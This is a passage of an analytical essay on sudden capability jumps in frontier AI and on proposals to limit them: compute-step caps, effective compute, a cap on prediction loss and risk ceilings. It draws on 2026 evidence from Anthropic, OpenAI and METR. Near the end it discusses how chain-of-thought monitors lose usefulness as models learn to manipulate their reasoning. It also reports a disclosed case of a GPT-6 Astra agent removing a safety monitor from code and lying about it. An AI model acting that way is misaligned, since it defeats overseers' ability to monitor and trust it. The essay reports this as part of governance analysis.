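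The estimation methods are also fragile. The simplest is to choose a level of performance, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through the results. But there are few models at any one level, and a single pair of models can imply an absurd rate of improvement. GPT-5 matched xAI's Grok 4 about a month after Grok 4's release, with roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, a year would bring a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times. The difference surely arose because the two companies used different methods, not because methods improved fivefold in a month.

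More complex statistical models also handle this badly if they assume that every company's methods are equally good on a given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this assumption could reduce the rate in one of these studies to as little as a ninth of its original value. The estimate also depends on the test used, as *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) notes, and companies tend to train hardest for popular tests.

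Researchers also disagree about what has improved. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If efficiency improves 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two models' designs are not very different. Beren Millidge, whom Epoch cites, attributes most of the gain to better training text. Alternatively, a few inventions may have become more valuable as companies used more compute.

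### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues found direct evidence of such an effect. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes more compute for both. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, whereas the gains from most of the smaller improvements they tested stayed about the same.

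The team added up the known improvements since 2012. For small models, the total gain was below 100x. At the compute that companies used in 2023, the estimated gain was about 3,360x, mostly from the switch to transformers and the better balance between model size and training text that Hoffmann and colleagues found. That is less than the 22,000x that Ho and colleagues estimated for the same period. The 3,360x figure was extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude in compute from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and it is sensitive to the exact slopes of the curves.

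If the effect is real, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a series of *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, gains 63% a year in efficiency over an LSTM as compute increases. Measured against an ordinary transformer, the yearly gain is zero, because the advantage over that design is always about 2x. If a company quadrupled its training compute in a year, the same model would therefore be a step of about 6.5x measured against the LSTM and 4x measured against the transformer.

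Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives another example. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, hardly helps small models but is very useful in large ones. Layer normalisation, which stabilises training, helps at every size.

Scale-dependence also gives some support for limiting compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats it as moderate evidence that limits on algorithms alone would be ineffective, since existing methods would yield more as compute grew. If companies cannot increase their compute, they lose part of the gain from their algorithms and may never discover methods that work only at large scale.

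### Limiting effective compute instead

A limit on effective compute, which counts better methods as well as raw compute, would in principle cover most of these channels. If a developer triples its training compute and its methods have become 3.3 times as efficient, its effective compute grows about 10x, which a 4x limit would forbid.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) suggests how companies probably measure efficiency gains. In its invented example, a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The company then uses the 2025 scaling curve to work out how much compute the old methods would have needed to match the new model's performance. The answer is 10^26 FLOP, so the new methods are about 3.3 times more efficient.

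The company could also train a smaller model with the new methods and 2025's compute, 10^25. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that model, the gain is only 2.5x, because the new methods help more at larger scales. The effective step from the 2025 model to the 2026 one is then 7.5x instead of 10x. Davidson wanted to know whether AI could keep improving itself without more compute, and he concluded that the two ways of measuring the gain differ little if companies measure progress every few months.

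The true step can be much larger than the reported one when a company judges a new method from small experiments. Davidson also imagines a design that is 1.1 times more efficient than the old one at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times more efficient at 10^25. A developer that tested it only at the smaller scale and then tripled its training compute would report an effective step of 3.3x, within a 4x limit, although the true step would be 12x.

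The comparison that gave 10x suits the rule best, because it estimates how much further the old recipe would have had to be scaled to produce this model. But it requires extending the old scaling curve to a level of compute at which nobody has used the old recipe, and sometimes there may be no answer. If a model without reasoning training would never reach o1's score on hard mathematics problems, however much pre-training it had, the effective step on that test has no upper limit. On other tests the reasoning model may be only slightly ahead, as the WeirdML results suggest, so the size of the step depends on the test.

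Effective compute is therefore a measurement of capability converted into FLOP. Anthropic estimated it mainly from prediction loss, and Ruan and colleagues estimated it from test scores. A limit on effective compute gives up much of what made compute attractive to regulators. Nobody can measure a model's effective compute before training, and an outsider needs both the model and a reliable scaling curve for the older method to check the figure. The developer must also choose which capability to measure, since a limit based on one test will miss progress on the others. OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 makes this choice explicit by limiting prediction loss itself.

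## 2026: sudden gains on some tests, steady gains on average

Most experiments on sudden jumps used models far smaller than those a compute limit would cover. The frontier models released in 2026 provide rougher evidence at full scale. Several made abrupt gains on particular tests, while the best-known index of overall capability rose at about the same rate as it had since 2024.

### Mythos Preview on Anthropic's index

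Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 without releasing it to the public. The company tracks its models' progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses both internal and outside tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Earlier Claude models had stayed close to a straight line on this index, but Mythos Preview was well above that line.

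The size of the speedup depends on where the new trend begins. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports two estimates from Anthropic. If the break comes at Claude Opus 4.5, the index grew by 15.5 points a year before it and 28.8 after, or 1.86 times as fast. If the break comes at Opus 4.6, released two months before the Mythos announcement, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times as fast. The second estimate depends on very few models, so one unusual model could change it a great deal.

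The "over eight months" in the title comes from the steeper estimate, since two months at 4.28 times the old rate equal about 8.6 months of earlier progress. At that estimate's slope of 67.4 points a year, the gain over two months would be 11 points. The article's reading of Anthropic's chart gives a smaller jump, from about 153 to about 161, which would have taken about six months at the old rate. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also estimates about six months of progress in two, or in three if the model needed another month to reach full release. Six months is the safer figure, and it is still about three times the usual pace.

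Anthropic said it did not know whether the faster trend would continue. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the earlier trend, and Mythos Preview was probably an outlier, according to Forecasting AI Futures. That matters for forecasts of AI progress but is less reassuring for iterative deployment, because a company that moves from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview has to prepare for the whole jump, even if the model after that is unremarkable.

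Converting the jump into METR's time horizons gives only very rough estimates. Forecasting AI Futures added 2.86 doublings to Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours to get 87 hours. Todd estimated about 40 hours from the correlation between Anthropic's index and METR's results. METR itself reported only a lower bound of 16 hours, because its test had too few long tasks to measure the model properly.

### Finishing a network range

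The UK's AI Security Institute tests models' hacking ability on a *network range*, a simulated computer network that takes 32 steps to get through. The previous model completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of its 10 runs.

An average of 16 steps is a poor guide to a model's chance of finishing. A model would average 16 if it always got stuck at the 17th step and never finished, or if it finished half its runs and failed at the first step in the others. If every step were equally hard and a run ended at the first failure, the same average would imply a finish rate of about 22%. A developer who knew only the average could not have predicted whether the next model would begin to finish runs. One who had recorded where each run stopped would at least have known which steps were stopping the model.

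Three finishes out of ten is good evidence that the model can finish the range, but weak evidence of how reliably it does so, because a true finish rate between about 7% and 65% could plausibly produce that result.

Counting only finished runs is an all-or-nothing metric, so the sudden rise may hide gradual progress on the individual steps.

### ARC-AGI-3 from March to September

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules and the aim of an unfamiliar interactive puzzle without instructions. People can solve all of its puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, released it in March 2026 and has published these leading scores:

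| When | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| At the March release, as revised in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard software | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, with context-management features designed by OpenAI | 99.9% |

A developer who extrapolated in a straight line from scores below 1% would not have expected 30% four months later. The rise looks more regular when the scores are converted to odds. The odds grew about 86-fold between March and July and almost fourfold in the next six weeks, or roughly threefold per month in both periods. With only three data points, from two companies, this could easily be a coincidence. Even if it isn't, a forecaster would have had to know in March that odds were the right scale to extrapolate.

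The last two rows show a jump of 37 points between two tests of the same model on the same day, caused entirely by the software around the model. The ARC Prize Foundation uses 62.7% to compare the model with others, because every developer's model ran with the same software. But a customer who has the extra features gets the higher performance from the same training compute.

### The steady index

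On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. This gain of about 16 points a year is close to the 14 or 15 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the period since 2024. Progress at the frontier was already much faster in that period than before, and it did not speed up again.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about language models, also judged Mythos Preview to be near trend. This seems to contradict Anthropic's chart. Todd first suspected that the two indexes contained different tests, and that Anthropic's included more programming and agent work. A reader replied that the outside estimate used Anthropic's own data, which the writer Ramez Naam had converted to Epoch's scale to compare Mythos Preview with models from OpenAI and Google.

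If the reader is right, the main difference is the baseline. Mythos Preview was far above the line through earlier Claude models and close to the line through the best models from all companies. Both could be true because, as Todd notes, Anthropic had been behind on the index and may have been catching up. The conversion is not fully reliable. Forecasting AI Futures reports that at least one older Claude model's score did not match its public one.

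Like distillation, catching up in this way can be a large step for the company's own safeguards, even though it is a modest one for society. The 4x rule addresses the company's problem because it compares each model with the same developer's previous one.

### How an average hides a jump

Epoch's index combines 37 tests using a method more elaborate than a plain average, but a plain average is enough to show the effect. Suppose a new model gains 2 points on 36 of the tests and jumps from 5% to 90% on the last. The average rises by 4.2 points instead of 2. On a chart with ordinary variation between models, nobody would recognize that as a new ability.

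An average can also rise steadily because of jumps, just as many suddenly learned skills can add up to a smooth fall in loss. If every new model gains 85 points on two of the 37 tests and none on the rest, the average rises 4.6 points each time. A steady rise in the index could therefore come from gradual progress everywhere or from regular jumps, and we can only tell which by looking at scores on individual tests.

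Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that calling a step large or small requires a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat. He thinks AI has no such scale, because every available measure is related to capability but not identical to it. On this view, an 8-point gain on Anthropic's index cannot be compared directly with an earlier 8-point gain on the same index.

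Lewis's objection weakens claims of steady progress as much as claims of acceleration. It matters less for tests with a fixed practical meaning, such as whether a model can finish a network range, because their results do not depend on the units of an index. A safety rule would therefore do better to define an unacceptable step by outcomes like this.

### The missing denominator

To judge a limit on compute steps, people need to divide the capability step by the compute step. They can estimate only the capability step for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic has not published the model's training compute. Forecasting AI Futures found no reliable compute estimates for other recent models.

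Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, speculated from Anthropic's total supply of computing power that Mythos Preview took around 10^27 FLOP to train. That would be roughly on the long-run trend for the largest training runs. Todd points out that Mythos Preview cost customers about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests that it is about five times larger.

Price is a poor guide to a model's size because it also depends on demand and the company's target profit. Even if the size were known, the increase in training compute would still be uncertain. A model five times larger takes about five times the compute if it is trained on the same amount of text. Under the recipe of Hoffmann and colleagues, it would also be trained on five times as much text, so it would take 25 times the compute. The table shows what each possibility would mean for the 8-point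 gain read from Anthropic's chart.

| Assumed compute step | Index points per doubling of compute | Under the 4x rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 8.0 | Allowed |
| 5x | 3.4 | One model needed in between |
| 25x | 1.7 | Two models needed in between |

GPT-4.5 gained about 3.4 points per doubling of pre-training compute over GPT-4, on Epoch's version of the index. If the 5x guess is right, Mythos Preview got an ordinary return on an unusually large increase in compute, and a cap would have split the jump into smaller steps. If the true figure is 2x, the jump came mostly from better methods, and a cap would not have prevented it. Anthropic's account somewhat supports the second possibility. It attributed the gains it could identify to human research, which it declined to describe because the details were sensitive. But that leaves open how much came from scale.

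The year's most discussed jump therefore doesn't show whether a 4x limit would have worked. The missing information is the ratio of the model's compute to its predecessor's, which Anthropic could easily calculate. To enforce a limit on compute steps, companies would need to disclose that ratio at least to an inspector. Public data on how capability changed with past compute steps would make it much easier to choose the limit.

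### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, an outside organisation, did see Anthropic's compute data while preparing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They examined test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and improvements in algorithms, and interviewed about 15 employees.

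They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Anthropic's version of the index was growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's interpretation that Anthropic had made about two years of historical progress in one.

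METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is the year's most important finding for a compute limit. Suppose Anthropic's compute kept growing by the same multiple each year while its index went from gaining about 15 points a year to about 29. A regulator who had chosen a 4x limit because it used to bring a tolerable gain would now be allowing nearly twice that gain, even if every model complied.

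The estimate varies with the method. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old rate, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. The 1.4 figure is easier to reconcile with Epoch's steady index.

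Unreleased models account for part of the disagreement as well. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that the company had not released. Three such models finished training between July and October. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could support a story of one jump at Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. With the internal models added, the same data look like a sustained acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

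The company may develop several internal models between two public releases, so outsiders can see a sudden jump where its own researchers see steady progress. Since better methods drove the acceleration, the 4x rule might not have made the next public release any less surprising.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers. Anthropic had been more cautious in April, when its staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about 4 times as productive. The company estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger. By October, staff with the best internal model reported being 12 times as productive, and METR estimated that overall progress was already about double the old rate. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, so the comparison may mean only that people are bad at judging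 their own productivity. If it reflects a real change, progress responds more strongly to AI assistance than Anthropic expected.

Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, by her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. The company did not say whether it agreed, but its co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stood against the policy, in a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

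Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and both teams were unsure how to interpret much of it. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but said that revealing the cause of the speed-up would help other companies go faster. That is a serious reason, and it would apply equally to publishing how efficiently each new model used its compute.

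### Tests a program can mark, and work it can't

The index mainly measures tasks with easily checked answers, which Infobae lists among METR's reasons for thinking that it may have overstated the acceleration. METR's next study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), examined this directly with an updated set of tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress on some abilities was still exponential, but the models remained weaker at judgement than at programming.

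In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Zero useful designs is an all-or-nothing result, so it gives no more warning of a later jump than GPT-3's early zeros in arithmetic did.

The newest models show a similar gap on ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two in the title, which scored highest on Epoch's index. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that from June to October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's tests implied. He argues that automatically graded tests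 select for tasks that are tidier than real work.

These results are a good reason to doubt that a rise on the index brings an equal rise in economic usefulness. They are less reassuring about hacking, because a program can often check whether an attempt succeeded, which lets developers train models on it by reinforcement learning. The same is true of mathematical proof, and Zvi's *AI #196* describes a rapid run of new proofs by AI systems that autumn. If sudden gains are most likely where success is easy to check, a company's models could improve slowly at most everyday work and still jump in an ability that the company's safeguards are meant to contain.

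## November 2026: OpenAI's proposal to limit prediction loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies track their progress by prediction loss and agree not to push it below certain levels until they can monitor their models better. OpenAI published four years of its own loss figures in support of the proposal, although companies usually treat such figures as trade secrets, according to the Hindustan Times. Prediction loss is a possible alternative to compute as the unit for a limit.

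### Thirteen base models and one body of code

The figures describe *base models*, which have been pre-trained but not post-trained. Pachocki thinks pre-training creates a model's abilities, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then mostly bring them out. OpenAI measured loss on a fixed snapshot of its own code, which it had kept out of training. The measurements cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra and Denain (2026).

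The second column of the table is calculated from the loss and gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model assigned to the correct token.

| Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Model | Ability that Pachocki ties to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | over 45% | Recent models | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
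| about 0.76 | 47% | Not named | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Future models | Unknown |

The figure rose only from 37% to 47% between the first ChatGPT and a model that answers research questions. Pachocki left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their training text makes their skill at predicting code a poor measure of their general ability.

OpenAI had tested its models on unsolved problems in mathematics for more than a year. When it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, Pachocki writes, answers to questions that he and his colleagues had long thought about appeared one after another in a single office chat. He thinks a similar run of results could come in pre-training research as soon as 2027, because researchers in that field have often overlooked simple ideas for years.

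He doesn't claim that anyone foresaw these results. Zvi quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who put it more bluntly: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where." Ganguli and colleagues had described the same problem in 2022, when the models in question struggled with three-digit sums.

Loss has also been falling much faster since early 2026. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and 0.156 a year after, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki credits most of the change to long-term investment in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation, though he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

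He expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be, and warns that OpenAI may not be testing for them. A developer at 0.76 would reach that range in five or six months if the recent slope continues, or in roughly three years at the earlier slope.

### The same fall in units of compute

The 2020 scaling law gives a way to compare these figures with the 4x rule. What follows is an illustration and not an estimate of what OpenAI spent. Under that law, loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, so the compute ratio between two models is the ratio of their losses to the power 20. For the fall from GPT-4's loss to that of the model that did so well at mathematics,

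(0.91 / 0.76)^20 ≈ 37

A 37x increase is between two and three 4x steps. A developer that started at GPT-4 and followed the rule would have released models with losses of about 0.85 and 0.79 before reaching 0.76. The second model would have been just below 0.8, where Pachocki places the first big gains in hacking and mathematics, so the public would have had some warning before the 0.76 model.

The rule would help less with the next stretch. One 4x step from 0.76 leads to about 0.71, just short of the window Pachocki is worried about, and a second leads to 0.66, which is past it. A developer could comply and still cross the entire window between one release and the next.

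The exponent may not apply to OpenAI's data. Kaplan and colleagues fitted it to web text and to much smaller models, and loss on code may fall at a different rate. Their formula sets no floor on loss. It also assumes that the training recipe stays the same, but a company can lower its loss on code without extra compute by adding more code to its training text.

The data give a reason for doubt. Near a loss of 0.8, a fall of 0.156 a year would mean, at this exponent, that effective compute was growing about 50x a year, while Anthropic treats 9x a year as normal for the field in its policy. Loss on this code may respond more strongly to compute than the 2020 law implies, or OpenAI may have put several years of accumulated improvements into a few months of releases, which would fit what Pachocki says about long-term investment. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these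 explanations.

### Is loss a better unit than compute?

A cap on loss limits pre-training more reliably than a cap on compute. If a company learns to reach a loss of 0.70 with a tenth of the compute it used to need, a cap on compute lets it do the equivalent of ten times more training, while a cap on loss still stops it at the same point. Developers also watch loss throughout a training run, so a company could halt a run when it reached an agreed value. That wouldn't work with a test of hacking skill, which takes much longer to run and often needs fine-tuning first. Cotra, in a comment quoted by Zvi, calls perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" for many possible ways of pacing AI.

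Du's models of three different sizes began to improve on exams at the same loss, which is evidence that ability follows loss more closely than it follows compute. But Du's team could identify that threshold only after its models had crossed it. Likewise, no one can predict from OpenAI's record what a model with a loss of 0.72 will be able to do.

A limit on loss would also miss any gains made after pre-training. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its loss. Zvi, who welcomes the metric, thinks it leaves out "at least half the picture". He points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss. Over much of that period, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose from 125.8 (GPT-4) to 150 (GPT-5). A cap set slightly below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that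 progress.

Ivanov tried to measure the gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using models whose parameters anyone can download. Among reasoning models built on base models of equal loss, scores on Epoch's index rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of open models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result changed little whether loss was measured on code, web text or a mixture. If it also holds for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress.

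Ivanov is unsure that it carries over, especially to a world with a cap, and there is reason to think 52% would be too low there. Companies that could no longer gain from pre-training would put more effort into everything else. Compute shifted this way at OpenAI in August 2026, after the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. In the following week, compute assigned to Astra-class models fell 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed compute, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

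Loss can also start falling faster without overall ability improving any faster. OpenAI's loss began to fall seven times faster in 2026, yet the top score on Epoch's index kept rising at about 16 points a year. Post-training may have driven most of the earlier gains and pre-training more of the recent ones, with the total rate hardly changing. Or the index may give too little weight to abilities such as research mathematics, in which case loss reflects important progress that the index misses. A company choosing a limit would need to know which explanation is true, because the acceleration in loss looks fairly harmless under the first and like an early warning under the second.

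Loss also doesn't reflect how much a model costs to run. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. A user with a fixed budget can therefore give the cheaper model more inference compute.

### Comparing one company's loss with another's

Pachocki names three weaknesses in his metric besides its neglect of post-training. Companies measure loss on different data, loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, and nobody knows how low loss can go.

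The first of these is partly a matter of units. Companies use different programs, called tokenizers, to split text into tokens. Suppose a model's errors on 1,000 bytes of code (about 1,000 characters) add up to 200 nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. If its tokenizer splits the code into 250 tokens, the loss is 0.80 nats per token. If another tokenizer splits the same code into 200 longer tokens and the total error is unchanged, the loss is 1.00. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens gives about 0.29 bits per byte in both cases.

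Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested using bits per byte for comparisons between companies. He also gave the first figure from outside OpenAI, a loss of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model, which Microsoft ran on OpenAI's test code with OpenAI's permission. That is close to the loss of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The two numbers are comparable because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer, but other companies generally have neither that tokenizer nor OpenAI's private code.

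Microsoft's result could also help test Pachocki's main claim, that loss largely determines what a model can become. If he is right, MAI-2 should be able to match GPT-5.6 Sol after similar post-training. A large remaining gap would suggest that the training text or the later stages matter more than he thinks.

Zvi would at first accept loss figures that can't be compared between companies, because the most useful information is how loss changes between successive models in a family. A change of tokenizer can distort even this comparison. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and some readers worry that its graph doesn't correct for the switch. If the newer tokenizer makes longer tokens out of code, progress after GPT-4 would look smaller than it was. That couldn't explain the steep fall in loss in 2026, which came much later. Toby Ord worries more broadly that the shape of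 the whole curve might be an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

Companies now want their loss to look low. Unlike a voluntary graph, a binding limit would give them a reason to make it look high. A company could do that by leaving much of its code data out of pre-training and adding it in a later stage. Pachocki observes that new methods can blur the boundary between the stages of training. An inspector would have to check the whole process, including which text the company used and when, not only the loss at the end of pre-training.

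### What a lower average can hide

The second weakness is that loss doesn't measure performance on any particular task. Loss fell as OpenAI's models got better at mathematics, but many other things about those models improved too, and Zvi asks how much of the connection exists only because everything improves over time. Giving base models with different losses the same post-training and comparing them on the same problems would settle this, but Pachocki's essay doesn't include that experiment.

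Researchers at Google DeepMind had already shown that a model can fail at a task despite a low loss. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied the simple task of copying a string of zeros and ones. They proved, for a broad class of transformers, that if a model confidently copies some string correctly at every length, then at great enough lengths it copies another string wrongly, with almost as low a loss on that string.

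The proof relies on the fact that, as inputs get longer, two strings that differ in only a digit or so can become nearly indistinguishable to these networks. Given a long row of zeros that ends in a one, the model therefore writes only zeros. This gets one digit wrong, but the loss is an average over all the digits. If the model gave the correct final digit a probability of 1%, the loss on that digit would be 4.6, which adds less than 0.005 to the average over 1,000 digits. The team saw the same tendency, with more noise, in Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model.

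This poses the same problem for a limit on loss as GPT-3's addition did, when a rare skill hardly changed the average loss. One wrong character can stop a program from running, so the loss may not show the difference between an attack that fails and one that works.

Veličković and colleagues also examined how confidence affects loss. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, is right a fraction *a* of the time, and always gives its chosen answer the probability *c*. Then

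loss = −*a* ln *c* − (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *c*)

A model that is right 80% of the time and 80% confident has a loss of 0.50. One that is right 85% of the time but 97% confident has a loss of 0.55, because loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so the more accurate model looks weaker. In the team's experiments, such reversals arose mainly when the test data differed from the training data. They are therefore a greater risk when companies with different training text all use the same test than when OpenAI compares its own models on its own code.

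This work appeared ten months before Pachocki's essay, but PYMNTS mentions the same caution from Google DeepMind researchers in its account of the proposal.

It is hard to decide how far apart successive limits should be because the lowest possible loss is unknown. Suppose, for illustration, that the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.50. A fall from 0.91 to 0.86 would then remove 12% of the avoidable error, while a fall from 0.60 to 0.55 would remove half of it. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to produce larger jumps in ability as models approach that minimum, so equal steps in loss would become less and less safe, at a rate nobody could predict.

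### A level instead of a step

Pachocki's proposal has two parts. First, by the time anyone first uses a model that reaches the 0.68 to 0.70 window, developers would have agreed on how to evaluate such models and how to attack one another's arguments that they are safe. Second, developers would commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and exceed each one only after a specific advance in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

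This would limit a model's level, whereas the 4x rule limits its distance from the previous model. A company at 0.76 could reach the first limit in a single release, so the largest possible step would depend on the spacing between limits. A natural place for the first limit would be just above 0.70, but the essay gives no number. Pachocki's window is extrapolated from recent progress, and a dangerous ability could just as well appear at 0.73.

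Pachocki's example of the advance that would let companies proceed is a successor to *chain-of-thought monitors*, which read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is planning something it shouldn't. They work best if developers don't train the reasoning to look good, since the model then has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. In a September essay, *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki explained why he thinks the method is becoming less useful. According to The Next Web's summary, models now mix their reasoning with messages that companies must supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it.

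I think tying the limit to monitoring is the proposal's best feature, because it calls for better safeguards before the next jump without needing to predict what the jump will be. But this depends on the milestone being real. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters pointed out that OpenAI hadn't specified what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it. Even a monitor that catches every known trick may miss a new one that arrives with a new ability.

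Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the essay and suggested that companies discuss perplexity under the White House accords, in which they had agreed to develop safety standards. Microsoft supported publishing loss figures, but neither the essay nor TechCrunch's report on it mentions another developer accepting a cap, according to The Vanguard USA. The Hindustan Times doubts in particular whether Anthropic and the makers of open models would agree to one.

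### Limits on shares of compute, on research and on risk

The AI Futures Project's August proposals do not require choosing a threshold for any one model. Each restricts a different part of a company's work, and some handle sudden jumps in ability better than others.

Under the first, companies would have to devote fixed shares of their compute to customers and to openly published safety research, leaving little for making models stronger. Auditors with broad access inside the companies could check this, and companies couldn't simply move the compute from one frontier project to another, as OpenAI did in August. But the AI Futures Project calculates that most of the time gained would come while models are still relatively weak, when extra time is least valuable. New models would arrive later, but their abilities could still surprise everyone.

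The rule that AI research may use only models at least nine months old has a larger effect when progress is fast, because models then improve more in nine months. If the company releases each model promptly, the rule also gives outsiders a long time to examine it before it is used to build its successors. Like the first rule, it would slow development without limiting how much better one model can be than the last.

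A ceiling on risk comes closest to dealing with jumps directly. Outside assessors would estimate the risk that each company's work creates over a coming period, and the government would cap it, for example at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. To stay under the ceiling, a company might need a plan for what to do if its next training run "ends up more capable than expected". Because uncertainty would count against it, the company would have a reason to take smaller steps when it couldn't forecast the result. The 1% example is lax compared with aviation, a comparison the project itself makes. American regulators require the chance of a catastrophic failure in an aircraft to be at most one in a billion per flight hour.

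But the estimates rest on judgement. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors for favourable answers and warns that a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. A compute share or a loss figure is cruder but harder to dispute. The project would therefore begin with the simple rules and move towards the ceiling on risk as assessors gained experience. It recommends measuring the overall pace with something like Epoch's index, including some private tests that companies can't train for.

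### Amodei's limits and Anthropic's silence

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, had already called for shared safety standards and a limit on the speed of progress. The news agency ANI reported that month that it set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

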